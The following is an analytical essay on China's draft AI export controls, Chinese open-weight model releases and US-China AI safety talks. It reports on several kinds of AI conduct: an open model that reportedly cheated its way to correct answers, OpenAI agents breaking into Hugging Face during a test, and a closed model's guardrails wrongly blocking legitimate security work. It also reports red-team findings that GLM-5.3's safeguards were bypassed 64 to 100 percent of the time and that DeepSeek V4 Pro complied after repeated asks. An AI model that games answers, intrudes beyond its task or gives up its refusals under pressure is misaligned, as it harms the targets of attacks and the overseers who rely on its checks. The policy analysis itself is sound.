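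The registrations do show that MOFCOM expects companies to notify it before they openly release a listed technology. Until October, a company that wanted to publish its weights abroad didn't have to tell the export-control authorities. Yuyuan Tantian also presented the result as good news. It wrote that AI companies could continue business "as usual", and the following day that internet users abroad were urging the developers of other Chinese open-source models to do the same. It contrasted this with the American framework of January 2025 and with an "alliance strategy" that it attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and said China "did not take this path".

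Beijing's decision to publicize two quick registrations suggests that it does not want foreigners to think the supply of open models is about to end. Companies also had some influence on the rules. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some of the AI items after a first draft and addressed many of the companies' concerns. Those consultations presumably included some of the meetings that Reuters reported in July. If so, the restrictions became milder, or at least clearer, after the companies gave their views.

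### What MOFCOM means by 扩散

MOFCOM's spokesperson cited both security and openness in explaining the AI controls. On security, the spokesperson said that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use tools such as the malicious-code generator to harm both China's national security and "the common security of humanity". The ministry wanted to prevent misuse and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The spokesperson cited openness when introducing the exceptions.

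The spokesperson added that China favours dialogue with other countries, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, to "jointly address the risks of AI technology proliferation and loss of control". This sentence has raised hopes among people who want an agreement. It goes further than earlier diplomatic texts, which condemned misuse but didn't treat the spread of the technology as a risk in itself.

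Much depends on how one reads 扩散 (*kuosan*), the word that this translation renders as "proliferation". It literally means spreading outwards, and Chinese speakers use it for ink in water, diseases, rumours and nuclear weapons. It appears in the Chinese name of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. English has a neutral word, "diffusion", and a more negative one, "proliferation", but Chinese speakers use 扩散 for both. A Chinese think tank's 2025 translation of the American "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" used 扩散 in the title and wrote of the "responsible 扩散" of AI and chips, where "proliferation" would not make sense in English.

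MOFCOM's spokesperson used the word 扩散 (*kuosan*) twice. The first time, while explaining the whole revision, the spokesperson spoke of "improper 扩散", which implies that some 扩散 is proper. That passage covered solar power and biomedicine as well as AI, so "improper spread" is the better translation. The second time, the spokesperson listed 扩散 alongside loss of control as a danger that countries should face together. "Proliferation" is a fair translation there, though "spread" would be safer. The spokesperson didn't use *fang kuosan*, the usual Chinese term for non-proliferation as a policy.

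When the ministry put ten American companies on its control list in June, it cited "non-proliferation and other international obligations", according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). That notice was based on the Export Control Law and the regulations on dual-use items. Announcement No. 48 is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. Its text doesn't mention non-proliferation, so the remarks about 扩散 come only from the spokesperson.

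The choice of law could be significant because the 2023 catalogue leaves technologies with both civilian and military uses to the dual-use regime. By putting AI in the catalogue instead, the ministries have treated it mainly as a matter of technology trade. However, the catalogue's general principles also allow a ban to protect national security or human health, or because a treaty requires one, so Beijing could use it to carry out an international agreement on AI if one existed. MOFCOM was retaliating against Washington when it cited non-proliferation in June, so the term's absence in October isn't strong evidence of what officials really want.

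### A non-proliferation rule or a guard on secrets

The draft is arguably China's first non-proliferation rule for AI. Earlier official texts asked developers to be careful or condemned terrorists in general terms. Now a ministry with the power to stop exports has proposed to ban all exports of AI that writes and disguises malware, and has given non-state actors as one reason. It has also accepted that Chinese companies will lose some business. Washington's negotiators could reasonably have asked for such a ban as a sign that Beijing was willing to withhold something.

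The trouble is that so little of the list looks like this. Of the nine items in the table, the ban on malicious code and the licence for finding vulnerabilities are clearly about what an attacker could do. The rules on data and on agents for the state protect Chinese secrets, and those on chips and clusters protect industrial know-how. The rules on large models and advanced agents could serve either purpose, but they measure size and rank instead of danger. None of the items that the ministry or the press has described concerns models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which is the threat that worries Hendrycks, Chan and many Chinese scholars most. (The biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of certain technology for pathogenic microorganisms, but this concerns laboratory technology and not AI.)

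Chinese state media also describe the draft mostly as a way to protect Chinese technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts say that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it has to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that officials and experts saw the draft as a sign of resolve to safeguard national security and "protect core technologies". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a republished Reuters report, puts the proposals in the context of competition with Washington but also notes the ministry's concern about misuse.

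The draft would also ban exports of the technology for making a promising new type of solar panel, though not of the panels themselves. MOFCOM justifies its solar controls by the use of solar technology in spaceflight, defence and unmanned equipment. That concern may be real, but China dominates the solar industry and also has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best methods. Because MOFCOM cites security even where China has a commercial motive, its security reasons for controlling AI deserve some caution too.

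The ministry's plan for updating the list also suggests that the government is protecting a technological advantage. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies promptly once they are "not advanced or outdated". A government worried about terrorists would have reason to keep some outdated technologies on the list, because old recipes for nerve agents still work.

The list probably serves both purposes, since export-control officials in most countries protect national advantage and public safety at once and don't always separate them. In effect, though, the draft would mainly protect secrets and data, with a small but real non-proliferation element covering cyberattacks. Companies could still publish powerful models, so the draft would do little to prevent a terrorist from obtaining a strong model that a Chinese developer had openly released.

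Still, the draft would give Beijing a new way to control open-source releases. MOFCOM would have a list with measurable thresholds, a system in which companies report releases in advance, and a legal theory under which publishing weights is an export. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they wouldn't need a new law. They could stop granting automatic licences for open-source releases, and companies would then have to wait for a decision on their applications.

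## Whether dangerous capabilities would end open releases

If the ministries adopt the October draft, MOFCOM could later stop granting the automatic licences it has promised for open releases. Observers disagree about whether it would do so as models become more dangerous. Those who expect China to support limits think it would, because a terrorist with a capable model could attack Chinese cities too, while those who expect China to refuse think the benefits of openness would again outweigh the danger. Webster expects restrictions only if officials run out of milder remedies. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, no open model could match it. By September anyone could download a Chinese model with similar hacking skills, which provides some evidence on who is right.

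### The releases since July 2026

Kimi K3 was the first of the new models to worry people. Within a day of Moonshot announcing it on 16 July, it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known web coding ranking, according to The Wire China. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

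Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. They first published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the best American models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was the best open model at hacking in June.

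In one test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models did so in about half of the tasks. The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the attack's 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

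The institutes had to switch off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 could probably attack a small, badly protected company if someone gave it a way in, but the test doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended bank.

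Chinese officials could have read the first version of this assessment before the weights came out. They may have found it reassuring, because it placed Kimi K3 well below the American models that already worried Beijing.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, would have reassured them less. Zhipu had trained it to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company thought the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Zhipu admitted that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

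The developer of GLM-5.3 published the model's weights at the end of August. CAISI found GLM-5.3 the best at hacking of the open models it had evaluated, but about four months behind the best American models, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos announced in April. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent.

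*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it gains if customers think an open Chinese one is dangerous. But testers with less at stake reported similar results. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

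On 17 August, Webster had asked whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of abilities like those of Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Zhipu published the weights and nobody in Beijing stopped it. Seven weeks after that, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that open releases would qualify for automatic licences under the draft controls. This is fairly strong evidence that hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview would not be enough, on its own, to make Beijing restrict open models. It is weaker evidence about how Beijing would treat more capable models or other kinds of danger.

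The releases continued after the October draft. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later and put the weights online in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It isn't clear whether Moonshot first registered the release with MOFCOM, as the October announcement seems to require for a model of that size.

People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, welcomed the new model. It published *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) on 21 November and an English version, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), six days later. Both say that open models give developing countries frontier abilities at low cost, and neither mentions hacking or the draft controls. The articles aren't policy, but it would be odd for the newspaper to print them if the leadership were about to end open releases.

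### Why no danger has led to a ban so far

Webster considers four dangers that might change Beijing's mind. Foreigners most often mention dissent, the danger that somebody might use an open model to get around censorship and organise a revolt. Webster thinks this is unlikely to trigger a ban. Any campaign that reached large numbers of Chinese people would have to use platforms that identify and watch their users. Running the best models at full capacity also takes hardware worth millions of dollars, which is hard to hide. And if people were discontented enough to overwhelm the police, the party would be in trouble with or without AI.

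Webster thinks cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. If a Chinese model contributed to a disaster, other countries might blame China as they did over Covid. But China's networks were already very vulnerable to foreign governments, and the United States doesn't need a Chinese model to attack them. A dangerous attacker needs skill and money as well as a good model. Anthropic had a team of experts and an enormous amount of computing power when it discovered what Mythos could do. Webster doubts that many groups want to attack China, have the necessary skill and resources, and lack only a better open model.

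That group may be larger than Webster suggests, because attacks are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which most criminal gangs could afford. The researchers were skilled, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

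Supporters of open release reply that defenders get the same tools. Papadatos of the research group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Chinese hospitals have this problem as much as American ones, so a wave of attacks in China would test Beijing's tolerance for open releases more seriously than any benchmark result.

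#### Biological weapons

The third danger is that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration of this could frighten Chinese leaders into imposing new controls.

Much less is known about the biological danger than about hacking. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. That test measured how willing the model was to answer, not whether its answers would help anyone make a pathogen. The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described above covered only hacking, and UK AISI warns that its findings there can't be applied to other abilities.

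Chinese testing seems to have the same gap. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that a leading government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks in 2025. It makes sense to test coding models for hacking skills, but not for knowledge of viruses. Officials may therefore be tolerating a biological risk that nobody has measured for them. If so, we can infer little from their inaction about how they would react if tests showed a serious biological risk.

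There is also reason to expect them to be stricter about biology. A software company can often repair a flaw within days. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became public. A few months' warning would help much less against a new pathogen, since a country can't repair its citizens' immune systems. A government that accepted GLM-5.3 could refuse an open model that was equally good at designing viruses without contradicting itself.

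#### An incident abroad

Finally, an accident in another country could frighten Beijing. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could make officials stop the most advanced open releases.

A smaller incident in July had no such effect. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's guardrails wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that closed models had caused the problem and an open one had helped to solve it. The incident is therefore a poor test of how Beijing would react if someone used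 a Chinese open model to cause serious damage.

### How much warning China would get

Several Chinese experts have told Webster that China can wait because American companies are ahead. If advanced AI turns out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. Beijing can then block the next Chinese release, or allow it with extra precautions learned from the American response.

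This only works if the gap is longer than the time Beijing needs to react. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For GLM-5.3, Epoch AI estimates a gap of 6 to 7 months, while CAISI found about four. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate, but anyone planning for safety should allow for four.

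The events after Mythos illustrate the effect of a gap of this length. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The last two rows of the table assume that the ministries finish the new catalogue at the pace of one of the last two revisions, which took about 194 days (July 2025) and 356 days (December 2023) from the start of consultation.

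| Event | Date | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 129 |
| Zhipu publishes the weights | About 28 August 2026 | 143 |
| The ministries publish the draft controls | 16 October 2026 | 192 |
| Public comment ends | 15 November 2026 | 222 |
| The ministries finish the catalogue, at the 2025 pace | Late April 2027 | 386 |
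| The ministries finish the catalogue, at the 2023 pace | Early October 2027 | 548 |

An ordinary rule would probably come too late. If MOFCOM had published a draft on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and moved at the pace of its 2025 revision, it would have finished in mid-October 2026, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public. At the pace of its 2023 revision, it would have finished at the end of March 2027. Even the faster revision took slightly longer than a six-month gap, not counting the time needed to write the draft.

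Beijing can act faster than an ordinary rule would allow, however. Its registration duty took effect on the day it was announced. Webster points out that the government can stop a release "through legal or other means", and a phone call to a company's founder would probably be enough. Once the new catalogue is in force, MOFCOM could also end the automatic licences and make companies wait for a decision. Any of these steps would take days or weeks, well within even a four-month gap.

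The harder part is recognising the danger and deciding to act. With Mythos this should have been easy, because Anthropic announced the danger on the first day. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos by early July. That was more than seven weeks before Zhipu released the weights of a model with similar abilities, so lack of time can't explain why they let the release go ahead. They may have thought the benefits outweighed the danger, or trusted Zhipu's safeguards, or had nobody responsible for deciding.

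The waiting strategy has another weakness that a longer gap wouldn't fix. An American company usually runs its best model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. The model might cause little harm there, but a similar model might still cause a great deal once criminals could run it privately. Beijing could therefore wrongly conclude from the American experience that an open release was safe.

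Chinese models can also trail American ones overall and still lead in one skill. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and by Zhipu's own figures the model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of that skill. If a Chinese company trained a model in a dangerous skill that no American company had trained for, China would face the danger first.

Users can also improve a model after its release. Loke and Casper note that researchers have made open models more capable of harm in biology and hacking with limited computing power. Beijing might block a model because an American one had just proved dangerous, but by then people could already be upgrading the previous Chinese release. To be safe, Beijing would have to stop open releases at some point below the dangerous level, and it couldn't work out from the American experience how far below.

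### Making open models safer without a ban

Beijing might recognize the danger and still not ban open releases. Webster mentions two milder measures: keeping dangerous material out of the training data and training models to refuse harmful requests. Companies can also choose to delay a release or keep a model closed. If these measures worked well enough, China could have both the open models and the security its leaders say they want.

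Refusals are the weakest of these for an open model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Once the weights are public, only the trained refusals necessarily stay with the model, and users can often remove those too. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro only occasionally refused a task in UK AISI's tests, and when it did, it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

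Removing an ability is more promising. Moonshot says it cut data on hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It also says it measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and that the model rivals the best American ones at ordinary coding. If both statements are true, a company can make a model much less useful to hackers without ruining it for programmers. Outsiders have been able to check since the weights came out in November.

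Leaving out data may work even better in biology than in cybersecurity. A good coding model will always know something about attacks because programmers have to understand bugs, but most customers of a general-purpose model don't need to know in detail how to make a virus more contagious. A government or a well-funded group could restore the missing knowledge with further training, so this measure mainly protects against people without much skill or money.

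Moonshot's decision may not have been entirely voluntary. The company announced it one week after MOFCOM proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and it isn't clear whether that ban could cover general-purpose models. If Moonshot expected a strict reading, it had good reason to limit its model's capabilities first. If that was its reason, the draft has already made one open model safer without stopping its release, as we would expect from Webster's account.

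*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a stricter alternative for the American market, which would require every capable model, open or closed, to pass tests on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. China could add tests like these to the ones the CAC already runs before a company may offer an AI service to the public. This would be a much narrower restriction than ending open releases, because only models that failed would have to be changed or kept closed.

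Without such tests, companies decide for themselves whether to publish weights, and they consider more than danger. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. It then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. A company worried mainly about misuse would have been more likely to publish the older model and hold back the newer one. Webster thinks Alibaba kept that version of Qwen 3.6 closed for business reasons. Alibaba's large cloud business lets it serve many users itself and sell them other services, which a start-up like Moonshot can't do as easily.

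Keeping a Qwen model closed keeps its weights from criminals, whatever Alibaba's reasons. But the protection lasts only as long as Alibaba has a business reason to keep the model closed, and competition can quickly remove that reason. Three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba announced that it would release Qwen 3.8 openly.

Competition also limits what a careful company can achieve by itself. Someone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro unhelpful for hacking can download GLM-5.3 instead. Zhipu could delay its release by two weeks without much harm to its business, but with a year's delay it would have lost its customers to Moonshot and Alibaba. Only the government can make all of them wait, and even then a foreign company might publish a similar model.

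## Whether China would accept limits negotiated with the United States

Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing a model, but it can't stop an American company from publishing a similar one. A rule that both governments accepted would solve most of that problem. It would also constrain Beijing more than a domestic control does. China's Ministry of Commerce can lift its own restrictions whenever they become inconvenient, whereas a promise to Washington would be awkward to break and would only be worth making if the Americans kept their side. In 2026 Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks and to set up an emergency line. It's much less clear whether Beijing would accept a limit, partly because neither government seems to have proposed one.

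### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on no limits. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* This commitment was easy to make because each government presumably kept humans in control already, neither could check on the other, and neither had to give up any technology.

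AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after the summit but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. The White House's May *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but didn't mention AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. That may be why the fact sheet left out AI, on which the two sides had little more than a plan to talk.

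Relations were unfriendly in the following months. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the American side of the talks, said the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning their dialogue. The same day, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bessent had threatened sanctions against the Chinese companies whose models the talks would concern. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators had concluded that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race.

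### New York and Washington

*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, 2026) lists three items on the two countries' September agenda: joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal for laboratories to police themselves and share data on threats, and American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. Beijing aired its own conditions through a commentary account of the state broadcaster. These conditions, which Khalid describes as procedural, included a demand to define terms jointly.

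Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how this would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The spokesperson didn't mention the American proposal in the remarks reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

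A promise from He Lifeng and MOFCOM would have a better chance of taking effect than one from the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva but has little power over other agencies. But AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs and soybeans, so either government could use a safety measure as a bargaining chip or suspend it during a dispute about something else.

Trump then hosted Xi in Washington for a summit that ended on 25 September "without a formal AI agreement", according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Hours later the White House published its September *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence"). China confirmed both the next day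 in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Kelly and colleagues were still right in one sense, because neither outcome requires anyone to withhold anything. Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and wouldn't restrain either country's AI development. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other in a crisis. China seemed content with that, and on 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

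### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be the most useful item in the talks so far for non-proliferation, because a government needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to let a company publish it.

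Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

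Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. It isn't clear whether officials held one separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The American and Chinese announcements in September match almost word for word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ mainly in the timing of the next exchange, which the Americans promised "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, and in the name for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese announcement calls it AI.

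The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported only Xi's broader statement about human control and didn't mention any guardrails. Beijing may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but Washington will find it hard to hold China to the promise until Beijing confirms it publicly.

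In these announcements and readouts, neither government named the spread of models to terrorists, criminals or other non-state actors as a subject. China came closest in September, when its account of the leaders' meeting said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". China didn't specify whose misuse it meant. It could have meant a ransomware gang's or that of the US National Security Agency, which was reportedly preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking. The Americans referred only to "risks and benefits".

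MOFCOM's offer in October to discuss AI "proliferation" might have changed this, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen shows no sign that it did. Xi praised the two countries' joint work against drug trafficking and online fraud, both of which involve non-state criminals, then discussed AI without connecting it to that work. Readouts are short, and officials may have discussed criminal use of AI in private, especially since cyberattacks were on the September agenda. Still, nothing the two governments have published shows that they are already negotiating about proliferation.

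### The dispute over copied models

American officials also want China to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Before the May summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, the NSA and two other American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

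The public evidence against Moonshot is thin. Khalid notes that the administration had published no proof, and cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who thinks Moonshot didn't have time to copy Fable 5's answers. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 15 days later. But Fable 5 already had users before Washington's order shut it down on 12 June, so Moonshot could have collected answers then, or from older models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues more convincingly that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier. Copying could still have helped Moonshot, though, without being enough on its own.

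Distillation also spreads AI. If a company can reproduce much of a closed model's ability by training on its outputs, keeping the weights private doesn't fully contain that ability. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would then need to cover how developers monitor their customers, as well as what they publish. Chinese companies with closed models have the same problem, so in principle the two governments could work on it together.

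Washington has instead treated it mainly as Chinese theft. American officials who think Beijing knew about the theft won't be keen to show Chinese experts how to test for dangerous abilities, and Chinese officials who think the charge is an excuse for sanctions will probably see a request to restrain open models as another attempt to hurt Moonshot. Even so, China agreed to the incident channel 18 days after the agencies' accusation.

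### Each side sees the other as the danger

Bessent argued after Shenzhen that staying ahead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. Americans can also cite a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. If the suspicion is right, an agreement to keep AI from non-state actors wouldn't have covered that attack.

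Chinese officials have similar suspicions. They accuse Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). They can also point out that OpenAI's agents, not a Chinese company's, broke into Hugging Face in July. Khalid argues that Washington can't expect China to give up capabilities that the United States is already preparing to use. That is a good argument against asking China not to build a model like Mythos, but it is less persuasive against asking China not to publish one, since Beijing could keep the model for itself, as Washington does.

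Beijing also complains about American chip controls, but it hasn't made their removal a condition for talking. It joined the talks in New York even though chips were off the agenda, and Xi met Trump days after the latest restrictions. It might still demand chips in return for a real concession. But Washington may have less to offer than it thinks. When the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, Beijing told customs agents not to let it in, and in November 2026 Bessent was still seeing few orders.

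### Checking a promise about weights

An inspector can count missiles, and a missile that one country gives to another is no longer in its original silo. A developer whose model somebody has copied still has the original, so there is nothing missing to find. Copying is also quick. Over a ten-gigabit connection, Kimi K3's roughly 2.8 terabytes of weights would take less than 40 minutes to send:

(2.8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 2,240 seconds.

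Some breaches would still be easy to spot. Suppose both governments promised to stop their companies from publishing any model that could help a beginner make a pathogen. If a Chinese company published one anyway, American experts could download and test it without visiting China. That makes a promise about open releases easier to check than most other limits on AI, such as a cap on training or a ban on secret research.

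Private transfers are much harder to detect than public releases. If a government gave the weights to an ally, nobody else might know for years. If the weights appeared on a file-sharing site, Beijing could blame thieves, perhaps truthfully. The other side would discover even a public release only after it had happened, when nobody could recall the weights. Each government would therefore have to rely on the other's tests before release or be allowed to test the other's models itself.

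### Three possible measures

#### A notification channel

This would do China very little harm, since no Chinese company would lose customers. China might have to admit to an accident at one of its laboratories, which could embarrass a company or reveal a weakness, but it would decide for itself what to report.

The record so far is good but limited. China agreed to a channel within a week of the American proposal, and its scholars have practical ideas for running it. Sun Chenghao, who proposed multilateral export controls in the Tsinghua collection, wants each government to name the departments responsible and specify which incidents require notification, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). But as of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI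 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). There is also reason for doubt from 1999, when American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A channel wouldn't limit the spread of AI by itself, but it could help if the two sides defined "incident" broadly enough. If the British and American testers who examined Kimi K3 before its release had discovered something alarming, Washington could have used a channel to warn Beijing in time to stop Moonshot from releasing the model. The definition could also include the theft of model weights, so that the other country would know what attacks its hospitals and banks might soon face. Both uses would depend on companies telling their governments promptly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector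 involvement.

#### A common list of dangerous capabilities

The two governments could agree on a list of abilities that make a model dangerous and on how to test for them. Chinese documents already name many of the likely entries. TC260's framework covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the October draft covers malicious code. A list wouldn't oblige China to withhold anything, but foreigners could cite it when criticising Chinese releases. Testers would also have to share some sensitive knowledge, because a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen requires some knowledge of how to design one.

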